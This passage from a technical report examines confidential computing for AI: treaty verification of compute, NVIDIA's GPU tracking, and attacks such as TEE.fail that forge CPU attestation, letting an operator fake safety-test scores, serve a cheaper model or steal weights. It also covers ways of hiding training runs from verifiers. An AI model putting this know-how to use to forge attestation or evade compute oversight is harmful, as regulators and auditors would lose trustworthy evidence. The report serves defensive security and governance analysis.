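Counting operations on the chip would directly address the 43 missing hours, and H100s already have performance counters that do some of this counting. CC mode turns these counters off, so a meter for regulators would need a separate protected counter that reveals only a total. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, then another four years before enough chips have them. Starting from April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest.

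### Two proposals for verifying a treaty

Baker and colleagues break the verification of AI rules into four tasks. The first two are to check that the provider did the work it declared and that this work complied with the rules. The other two are to detect undeclared work on known clusters (the 43 hours) and on hidden ones (the 2,000 chips). A dishonest provider will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. The provider could also split a violation, hiding 1% of its chips and 1% of its hours. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose setting the alarm threshold for each task below the limit for the total.

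They look for evidence from six sources, which they call layers:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps
- sensors for power and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

In the first layer, each chip would sign a certificate for every job. The set of certificates would be complete only if chips could run only approved system software that always issues them, with no way for the owner to turn this off. This is much stricter than today's CC mode, which is optional, and it would still cover only chips the verifier can reach.

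To address hidden chips, Baker and colleagues consider hardware that needs permission to run work. In one such design, a GPU whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal speed, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. This creates a political problem, because whoever grants the licences can disable another country's computing. Alternatively, the country being checked could issue its own licences from a few known chips that the verifier watches. The verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one.

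Existing chips have none of this. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore take seriously the layers that rely on people instead of new hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper credits 1,254, any of whom might report a violation. A secret project on 2,000 chips might involve far fewer people, and the number could fall further as AI takes over engineering work.

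The paper concludes that states could eventually become confident in such a scheme, but that the hardware layers will probably be easy to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. This conclusion is based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the paper's own analysis of possible attacks. Nobody has yet tested the six layers together against a state that wanted to cheat.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put simple, single-purpose verification devices into data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides have inspected, where private material could be analysed. The scheme would not require a new generation of AI chips, which may explain why their estimate is shorter than the one for on-chip metering.

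The two studies differ on how large a violation must be to matter. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The example of 2,000 chips for 90 days is close to the bottom of that range. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small data centres too. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes.

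Ansari also cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. If small sites can keep up with the largest clusters, searching for buildings is a poor strategy. Tracking chips from the factory would still work as long as production stays concentrated, because each chip has to pass through one of very few manufacturers before anyone can hide it. However, this does little about chips already sold.

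### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA has begun to build part of an inventory, mainly to stop smuggling. In December 2025, it announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their GPUs and group them by site. NVIDIA said the software was read-only and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The announcement did not mention attestation or a way to measure location. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that the software used the GPUs' confidential-computing features and estimated a chip's location from its communication delay with NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an IP address would.

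The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and does use attestation. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the operator installs an open-source program on each server. Once a day, or on request, the program sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, and the operator's dashboard shows whether the GPU passed or failed.

Fleet Intelligence's attestation covers Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Hopper GPUs can use the monitoring but not the attestation, so the 100,000 H100s in the example would produce no signed reports through Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA's installation instructions, this use of attestation applies to systems that are not in CC mode. It uses the keys and reference values of confidential computing without providing confidentiality, so a pass is not evidence that CC mode is on.

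The evidence about location is weaker. NVIDIA's technical description covers the grouping of servers by site but not the timing method that Reuters reported. The physics behind such a method is sound. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. An operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, provided the chip itself signs the timed answer. Otherwise, a different computer nearby could reply in its place. Each millisecond spent signing adds 150 kilometres of uncertainty. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The same checks may also help show that a chip has stayed in a guarded building.

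Optional software is a weak defence against smuggling because operators can decline to use it, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. NVIDIA tightened the terms in November 2026. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, relaying Bloomberg) reported that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

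On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, audits them. NVIDIA will also continue to check at customers' sites that products have stayed where they are allowed to be. Its press release does not mention attestation. Fleet Intelligence's documentation suggests that audits of newer chips could use attestation, but NVIDIA has not said that they will.

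TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor a method for the location checks, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for companies that fail to comply. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, the equivalent of about 2.5% of NVIDIA's data-centre GPU shipments in 2023, which an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues puts at nearly four million.

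A chip in a permitted location can still do prohibited work for a customer abroad. The US Commerce Department's remote-access rules, in force since 19 November according to TecnoAndroid, address this. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says they require a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. Enforcing such a rule depends on someone knowing who is using the chips, usually the cloud company.

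### When the cloud company cannot see the work

Two years before these rules, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries for AI regulators, much as banks do against money laundering. They would keep records, verify what large customers were doing and refuse service to those that broke the rules. The paper found that a cloud company could probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size from data it already collects for billing and maintenance. The company would need to look at a customer's code and data to tell which data the customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

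Confidential computing hides some of this information from the cloud company. The company still knows how many GPUs a customer rents and for how long, how much power they draw and how much traffic leaves the servers, so it can still estimate an upper limit on the amount of computing. But it has more difficulty telling training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but besides power and network use they relied on signals from inside the server, such as how busy the GPU's cores and memory were. CC mode is designed to hide these signals, so even an honest cloud company might be unable to report what its largest customer was doing.

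A ban on confidential computing for large jobs would restore the view, but at the expense of customers with good reasons for secrecy. Heim and colleagues suggested that with more research, cloud companies could use the technology to let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. One way to do this is an attested summary:

1. The cloud company and the regulator approve a small reporting program and publish its source code and hash.
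2. A customer who wants many GPUs includes the program in its confidential virtual machine. The cloud company checks the attestation before it starts the job.
3. The program records a few facts, such as the GPU-hours used, whether the job was training, and whether the total passed 10^25 operations.
4. It signs these facts and sends them out. The model, data and code stay inside.
5. The cloud company compares the summary with its bill.

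The last step can expose unreported work. A customer who rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days is billed for 720,000 GPU-hours. If the signed summaries cover only 500,000 of those hours, the other 220,000 would have been enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations. The customer may have left the GPUs idle, but the cloud company can ask how those hours were used.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, presents tools of this general kind as a way to make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. But a dishonest customer can spread one training run across several cloud companies, so that each sees only a job below the limit. Ansari cites an example in which the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, are split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. The summaries would therefore have to identify the model at the start and end of each job, and the cloud companies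 would have to share that information with each other or send it to one regulator.

The arrangement also depends on a cloud company that is independent of its customer and willing to refuse jobs submitted without a summary. A developer that owns its data centres would be checking its own records of compute use, so a regulator would need its own inventory of the chips in those data centres and its own inspectors on site.

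## Known weaknesses and what they cost an attacker

Attested evidence, such as a signed chat answer or a cloud customer's compute summary, can be trusted only if the operator cannot read the TEE's memory or forge its attestation. Researchers have found ways to do both. How much this should worry a verifier depends on the access each attack requires, since a stranger on the internet, a cloud administrator and the owner of the building have very different levels of access.

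| Access needed | Known example | What the attacker gains | Cost | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network connection | Flaws in a service's own software | Whatever the attested program can read | No special equipment | Software update |
| A program on a shared GPU | Imperfect separation between parts of one GPU | A hidden channel between two cooperating programs | Rent for part of a GPU | A whole GPU for each customer |
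| Control of the host's software | CacheWarp, Heckler, TDXdown and other CPU flaws | Secrets from a confidential virtual machine, or influence over it | Administrator rights | Mostly microcode, firmware or software updates |
| Control of the host's software | Unencrypted metadata on the H100 | Signs of what the driver is doing, but no prompts | Administrator rights | Probably driver and firmware updates |
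| Brief physical access, plus control of the host's software | WireTap, TEE.fail | Keys for forging the CPU's attestation | Under $1,000 | New CPUs |
| A well-equipped laboratory | Opening the GPU's package | Possibly weights, prompts and the GPU's identity key | Unknown | New hardware |

### Remote users

The cheapest attacks don't require tampering with the hardware. The NEAR AI breach began with a flaw in the company's own software, and the relay attacks described earlier need only a position on the network. Both weaknesses are fixable with new software.

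A remote customer can also try to exploit a GPU that several customers share. An H100 can operate as several smaller GPUs, each with its own share of the memory and caches. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey by Wang and Oswald, describes research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that this kind of partition left a cache of memory addresses shared. Programs in different partitions could use that cache to pass information to each other. Both programs have to cooperate, so an attacker could smuggle data out of a partition this way but could not read the data of a customer whose program isn't cooperating.

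The survey does not establish whether the partitions also share other components. According to the survey, spying from one GPU on another is harder on the H100, because the attacker would need to reach the second GPU's memory over NVLink, and the H100's protections may block that access. A provider can avoid shared components by giving each confidential virtual machine a whole GPU.

### Malicious host software

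Confidential computing exists mainly to keep out the host's administrator, but many published attacks on it assume the attacker has administrator access to the host. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies from 2022 to 2026 on flaws in confidential virtual machines, eight on AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several of the better-known attacks in a timeline. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software-only attack to break the integrity protection of an AMD virtual machine. In 2024, Heckler and TDXdown affected Intel's TDX, and HyperTheft extracted a model's weights. In February 2025, Google reported that an AMD machine could accept malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how the CPU executes instructions.

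In the BadAML attack, a host supplies malicious hardware descriptions at start-up and can then read and change the virtual machine's private memory. The attack is closely related to a problem that Trail of Bits found in Meta's service. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Edgeless Systems reproduced BadAML on an AMD server, and that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for these descriptions, so a customer there cannot tell whether they are genuine. Measuring the descriptions and comparing them with known-good values would close this gap without new hardware.

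Chip makers can fix most flaws of this kind with new microcode or firmware. After an update, the CPU's attestation shows the new version, and a verifier can reject machines that still run the old one. HyperTheft is harder to fix because it exploited patterns in the encrypted memory. AMD responded to earlier attacks of this type with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 CPUs that stops the host's software from reading the encrypted memory.

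Patching a flaw does not restore trust in results signed before the patch. If a developer publishes a signed test score in March and researchers disclose a flaw in the firmware of the CPU that ran the test in May, the signature is still valid, but the developer might have used the flaw to alter the test. An auditor should record the firmware versions with every result so it knows which tests to repeat.

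### What the host can observe on an H100

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks in NVIDIA's part of the system. They tested a single H100 attached to an AMD confidential virtual machine, and followed six routes by which data moves between the two:

| Route | What NVIDIA protects | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's commands to the GPU | The content of commands and replies | Message headers and positions in the queue |
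| Driver's own memory transfers | The data | How long each transfer takes |
| Reports of memory errors | The content of the report | That an error has occurred |
| Shared CPU–GPU memory management | Most commands and signals, by encryption; the first set-up commands, by signature | Queue positions and completion signals during set-up |
| Commands to wipe memory | Their integrity, by signature | The commands themselves and the signals that report completion |
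| CUDA, which handles most user data | Unknown in detail, because the code is closed | Unknown |

On the first route, the host can track when the driver sends commands and sometimes infer a command's type from its header. By changing the queue positions, it might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, though it cannot alter their content.

The timing leak is on the second route. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the virtual machine's start and its shutdown. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed them could tell large ones from small ones. The driver uses these transfers to manage the GPU. The woman's prompt takes a different route, so the timings do not reveal its length.

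In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Gu and colleagues conclude that CC mode secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". This weakness is modest for a chat service, but it would matter more to a developer who wants to hide what kind of work a machine is doing, or to an auditor who needs to know that the operator did not interfere with a test.

The researchers recommend encrypting the metadata and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. NVIDIA could probably do much of this in software, since it distributes the relevant GPU firmware with its driver. The completion signals for memory wiping may be harder to protect because SEC2, the engine that sends them, can decrypt data but not encrypt it.

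The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not include a reply from the company. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for memory wiping, while older ones reused a key from another task. One of the new keys could encrypt the wiping commands, but the driver does not use it yet.

### TEE.fail

A server's CPU keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which it reads and writes over a memory bus. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it over this bus. In 2020, researchers estimated that equipment for intercepting this traffic cost about $170,000, which suggested that only a well-funded laboratory would try.

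Two attacks published in 2025 changed this estimate for older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to the Ritual engineer. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, could read and change protected memory. Both targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs.

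The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then extended its work to current DDR5 memory and disclosed the resulting attack, TEE.fail, on 28 October 2025. In their *TEE.fail* poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. At the $4 per GPU-hour used earlier, $1,000 would rent eight B200s for about 31 hours. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

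The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An operator has both, but an intruder in the data centre would still need stolen administrator rights or an accomplice.

The results were severe:

- **Intel's attestation.** The researchers extracted a key that certifies attestation keys from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With it they could sign false TDX and SGX reports, and verifiers accepted them.
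- **NVIDIA's attestation.** They passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, that passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.
- **Secrets inside a program.** They took the private key of a blockchain application directly from its TEE, which gave them the master key for the whole network. Protecting Intel's attestation keys better would not have prevented this.
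- **AMD.** They extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 CPU with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. The feature does not stop a device on the bus.

Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists AMD's attestation keys among the losses, but Chuang and colleagues report stealing attestation keys only from Intel CPUs. The AMD keys they describe belonged to software in the virtual machine. A chat service on an AMD server is still at risk, because the key that protects its users' connections is also in the virtual machine's memory.

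When the attack was disclosed, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't been used, because forged reports look valid and an operator that forged its own attestation would have every reason to hide it.

### Why a broken CPU undoes the GPU's guarantee

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attack does have that outcome, but the researchers do not report extracting any key from an NVIDIA GPU. They used a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different machine.

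Trustworthy software in the virtual machine normally prevents this swap, as in the earlier example of servers A and B. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the confidential virtual machine is the trust anchor for NVIDIA's technology (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). If an operator can forge the CPU's quote, a verifier has no reliable evidence of what software is running in that virtual machine.

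In the example of the woman with the blood test, the operator could run the chat service on an ordinary server, with the program changed to save every message. The operator would send her phone a forged CPU quote that lists the approved software and includes the server's public key, along with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. Her phone would find nothing wrong and encrypt the blood test for that server, where the operator could read it.

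A forged quote can contain any measurements, so attestation no longer supports the other claims either. The provider could appear to prove that it serves the audited model while running a cheaper one, or sign a test score without running the test. If a model's owner releases decryption keys based on attestation, the operator could also obtain the weights.

A key taken from one CPU can sign reports for software running on any other machine, so the operator doesn't need to tamper with the server that handles the woman's request. Each signed report contains an identifier for the CPU, so a verifier that keeps records might notice one CPU apparently running hundreds of servers. To avoid this, a careful operator would collect keys from more machines. At 15 minutes each, 100 CPUs would take 25 hours.

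### How the chip makers responded

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper lists a device that records traffic on the CPU's memory bus among the threats its design should withstand. The GPU cannot provide this protection, because the Intel or AMD CPU encrypts that traffic. Both companies exclude such attacks from their guarantees, so NVIDIA's stated goal went beyond what was guaranteed for the CPUs it relied on.

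In its response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable CPUs and to Xeon 6, and states that these physical attacks remain out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with a microcode update. In its response to the earlier Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, Intel recommended an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses, but not against WireTap, which only records traffic, as TEE.fail does.

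AMD plans no mitigations for DDR5 memory bus interposition because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

CyberInsider reported that the researchers notified all three companies between April and August 2025 and that all three acknowledged the findings. NVIDIA does not appear to have published an advisory of its own. A verifier should ask NVIDIA whether it still claims its system withstands recording on the memory bus, and on which CPUs.

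### The well-equipped laboratory

NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the GPU's package to probe its memory, and Gu and colleagues cite nobody who has tried it on an H100. An attacker who succeeded could probably read the model's weights and users' prompts.

The GPU's identity key would be a more valuable target than one customer's data. Whoever extracted it could sign false GPU reports until NVIDIA revoked the certificate. A state could afford to destroy many $30,000 GPUs while trying to extract one key. The estimated cost of attacking the memory bus fell from $170,000 to $1,000 within about five years, so a verifier should not assume that only laboratories will be able to attack the package.

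### Defences, and where they stop

**Patching and revocation** work well against flaws in the host's software, provided the verifier requires recent versions. They do much less against TEE.fail, because that attack worked on fully updated machines. Intel could revoke the certificate of a CPU whose key had leaked, but only after someone discovered the leak. Revoking every vulnerable CPU would take every current TDX server out of service.

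Programs can also protect their most sensitive data before writing it to memory. The researchers recommend such countermeasures, but The Hacker News notes they are likely to be expensive. The countermeasures would also have to cover Intel's attestation software, which a provider cannot rewrite.

**Lists of approved machines.** Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure places. A forged quote from an unlisted CPU would then fail even if its signature were valid. Apple's permanent record of the Google Cloud machines in its service could support this check. Apple also requires two independent roots of trust, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough.

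Somebody has to establish where each CPU is and keep the list of approved machines up to date. The list also does not protect against an owner who extracts the key from an approved machine.

**Proof of location.** A cloud company can sign a statement that a given CPU is in its own data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, apparently written in the first half of 2026, compares what was available:

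| Host | Signed proof that the machine is in its data centre | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Outsiders cannot match Microsoft's software layer to its published source code |
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes | No hardware encryption of memory, so Amazon must be trusted completely |
| Google Cloud | Only for its managed container service | An ordinary confidential virtual machine looks the same as one in somebody's basement |
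| OVH, OpenMetal and similar hosts | No | A genuine server looks the same as an attacker's |

According to the engineer, Google was working on a way to link its machines to their attestation. Intel had designed a standard format, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs for each CPU it controls, but had not yet released the tools. AMD had announced no equivalent.

If the operator won't sign, people can check the hardware themselves. The Proof of Cloud project sends witnesses to confirm that a particular host controls particular CPUs. Several blockchain networks have joined since TEE.fail, but each CPU needs its own visit, and the project had no searchable public register.

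**Encryption that does not repeat itself.** The underlying problem is that current server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically. If *K* is the key, *a* the location in memory and *m* the data, the CPU stores

*c* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *m*)

The same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise when a value returns without being able to decrypt it. The encrypted PCIe link to the GPU does not have this weakness because its cipher includes a count that increases with every message. Memory encryption could do the same by adding a count *n* for each block:

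*c* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *n*, *m*)

The CPU then has to store a count for every block and prevent an attacker from restoring an old count. With an eight-byte count for each 64-byte block, 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB of counts. Intel's SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption on servers to support 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues say that combining large memory with the older version's guarantees needs more research, and that any solution would require new CPUs.

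### When the operator is the suspect

For a bank that rents from a large cloud company, TEE.fail changes fairly little. According to the Ritual engineer, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider with $1,000 of equipment would have to get past them all. An insider would need to install the device on a running server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. The cloud company also has a strong commercial reason to prevent this, since one whistleblower could cost it far more than the stolen data was worth.

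Governments can pressure even an honest operator. The engineer points out that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each of which demands records and forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The engineer fears that the authorities could use such letters to obtain a cloud company's cooperation and a chip maker's keys, but calls the idea of obtaining the keys speculative. A power to demand records may not extend to altering a running server. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on American hardware would still have to consider that the US authorities might obtain this kind of help.

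Data centre guards can't be relied on to stop tampering by a provider that owns the site, because they work for that provider. A signed proof of location only confirms that the machine is somewhere the provider can access. A list of approved CPUs doesn't help either if the provider extracted their keys before the inspector arrived, because those keys remain valid.

An inspector could reduce this risk by watching the operator reset each Intel CPU to its factory state. Under Intel's new scheme, this gives the CPU a new identity and invalidates earlier endorsements. The inspector could then endorse the new identity and seal the server. After that, the seals, cameras or guards would have to reveal any unsupervised access, even a 15-minute visit. Doing this for the 12,500 servers in the earlier example would be a large and permanent operation.

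The verifier can also require several independent operators to run the same work, which makes results more reliable but secrets less safe. If each operator independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, and the verifier compares results from three operators running the same test, a false result can pass unnoticed only if all three are compromised. The probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But each operator also holds the model and the test questions, and the chance that at least one can steal them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

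## Deciding whether highly sensitive material can be entrusted to it

As the example of the three operators showed, a measure that protects the integrity of results can endanger secrets. Anyone deciding what to entrust to CC mode therefore has to know whether they need secrecy, integrity or both.

A breach of secrecy is permanent, because no patch or revoked certificate can retrieve a copy of a model's weights. A forged result is easier to recover from. If an auditor suspects that an operator faked a safety score in March, it can load weights with the same hash on a different machine in June and repeat the test, provided somebody kept the weights and the questions. People may have relied on the false score in the meantime. Even so, a regulator could reasonably accept signed scores from a developer's own data centre, provided it sometimes repeats a test elsewhere, and still refuse to send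 its most secret questions there.

### Five questions about the material

1. **Who would want it, and with what means?** Criminals and commercial rivals mostly attack over a network, while a state can also pay for a laboratory. The price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state would spend. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that states develop attack tools once and reuse them, so each further attack costs them little.
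2. **Who holds the machine?** This includes anyone who can give orders to the holder, such as a government. Since TEE.fail, a holder with $1,000 of equipment can forge a CPU's attestation.
3. **How long must the secret last?** The "store now, decrypt later" attack also works on the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which an operator can record. Providers can update the encryption in their software, but Ansari notes that replacing cryptography built into a chip means replacing the chip.
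4. **How much is lost if one machine fails?** One chat server handles a small share of all prompts, but a server that runs a model usually holds all of its weights.
5. **Would anyone notice?** A device on the memory bus leaves no mark in the attestation evidence. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

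If every server holds the same model, an attacker needs to break into only one to steal the weights, so the risk grows with the number of servers. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of breaking into any given server. With 1,000 servers, a chat service would lose the prompts on one server a year on average, but the chance that the weights leak within a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 50 servers, it is about 5%. These figures assume that the break-ins are independent. A stolen attestation key violates that assumption, because whoever holds it can impersonate any number of servers.

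Knowing who the likely attacker is and who holds the machine can be enough to decide. If a state wants the material and either holds the machine or can compel whoever does, CC mode should not be the reason for handing it over. If the likely attackers have no physical access, CC mode is a good defence. The other answers then determine what to add: stronger encryption if the material must stay secret for a long time, fewer machines if each one holds all of it, and outside monitoring if a theft would leave no trace.

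| Material | Who wants it, and who holds the machine | How long it must last, and the loss from one machine | Verdict on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts | Criminals and curious staff; usually a cloud company | Mostly months or years; a small share of prompts | Suitable, if someone independent has reviewed the software |
| Medical records | Criminals, occasionally a state; a hospital's cloud company | A patient's lifetime; the records on that machine | Suitable on an independent cloud, with encryption that should resist quantum computers |
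| Frontier model weights on another company's cloud | Rival companies and states; a cloud company that may also be a rival | Until equally capable models are common; the whole model | Worth using against the cloud's staff and ordinary intruders, but not enough against a state |
| Weights or test data shared between rival states | The other state, which may also be the host | Years; everything shared | Unsuitable in either state's own data centre. Replaceable test questions could go to a jointly guarded site, but frontier weights only if their owner could bear to lose them |
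| Classified material | Foreign intelligence services; a government or its contractor | Often decades; possibly people's lives | Unsuitable on the strength of CC mode. It can add a barrier inside a site already approved for the material |

Theft is hard to detect in all five cases, although a thief who sells medical records or publishes weights may reveal it. The verdicts depend more on the attacker than on the type of file. For example, if a government that can compel the cloud company wants a journalist's chat about a confidential source, that chat needs more protection than most medical records.

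### Security levels for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one before. A system at SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

Confidential computing is one of the measures RAND requires at SL4, along with four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers and protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

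If the layers are independent, adding more of them greatly lowers a state's chance of defeating them all. A state with a 50% chance of defeating any one layer would get through four layers 6.3% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. The CPU and the GPU each have their own protections, but CC mode should count as one layer because an attacker who forges the CPU's attestation also gets past the GPU's.

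RAND's experts disagreed widely about the top two security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. However, they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step. In mid-2024, RAND described it as not ready for production. Support for eight GPUs has since removed one practical obstacle, but the technology is still weak against physical attacks.

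Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) restates three conditions that RAND sets for TEEs at SL4 and SL5. NVIDIA's technology does not fully meet them:

- **The TEE protects against physical attacks.** It does not meet this condition, since NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all exclude sophisticated physical attacks.
- **A key generated and stored inside the TEE encrypts the weights.** A developer can arrange this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against the common alternative of leaving the key with a service that the cloud company runs, because the cloud company could then decrypt the weights itself.
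- **Someone has specified, audited and signed the code in advance.** This is possible for the serving software, but outsiders cannot audit NVIDIA's closed firmware.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it studies the technology partly to protect its own models, but these warnings are about a method it hopes to use.

### Physical safeguards for the highest level

The most detailed later work on SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from leading AI companies. The task force assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. It finds that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.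 It wants chips that control their own memory isolation and physically protect the memory where data is unencrypted.

In a "composition attack", someone combines several individually authorised operations to smuggle data out. Attestation would not catch this, because every program involved is on the approved list.

Their preliminary draft therefore surrounds the chips with other safeguards:

- The network has no connection to the outside world.
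- Buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against radio signals that computers give off.
- Nobody enters the protected area alone, and critical operations on the weights need two people's approval.
- Any link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.
- A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth slows theft even if everything else fails.

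The bandwidth limit works because weights are much larger than text. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days. The same link could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot.

The woman's chat service could not run on such a network, because her phone has to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind models that do research inside an AI company. RAND also allowed an exception to network isolation for weights in production use, and called for more research on how to serve a model to customers at SL5.

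The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which may require the government to take part. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies lack the government's authority and counterintelligence, and that they will underinvest because each extra layer of security costs more while much of the benefit goes to the public. Thiergart and colleagues are less certain and leave open whether private vetting of staff can be good enough.

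### Official guidance

The closest official guidance is a US draft from May 2026, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), which shows how to run an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a cloud TEE. The method is essentially the key release described earlier. The draft mentions government among the suitable industries, but the NIST laboratory that published it writes guidelines for federal information unrelated to national security. It can therefore serve as a starting point for a hospital but not as approval for an intelligence agency.

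Hospitals in the EU must also comply with data protection law. According to a newsletter from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Sweden's data protection authority has issued the first guidance of its kind on using TEEs to process personal data off the owner's premises. A hospital elsewhere in the EU should still ask its own authority. Even with attestation, a hospital needs a legal basis for using the records.

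We found no official guidance on running classified workloads in GPU TEEs. The NSA or its British, German and French counterparts may have issued some, so an agency should ask its security authority before deciding whether to use the technology.

Standards for the buildings are also unfinished. In July, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST (2026) also scheduled talks for a workshop that month on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from its own AI centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on radio emissions except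 for classified sites. A developer that only meets ordinary standards may therefore still be vulnerable to attack by a state.

### Dependence on the chip makers

Even a perfectly guarded building leaves the buyer dependent on NVIDIA in three ways:

| What NVIDIA controls | How it could harm a user, by choice or under orders |
|---|---|
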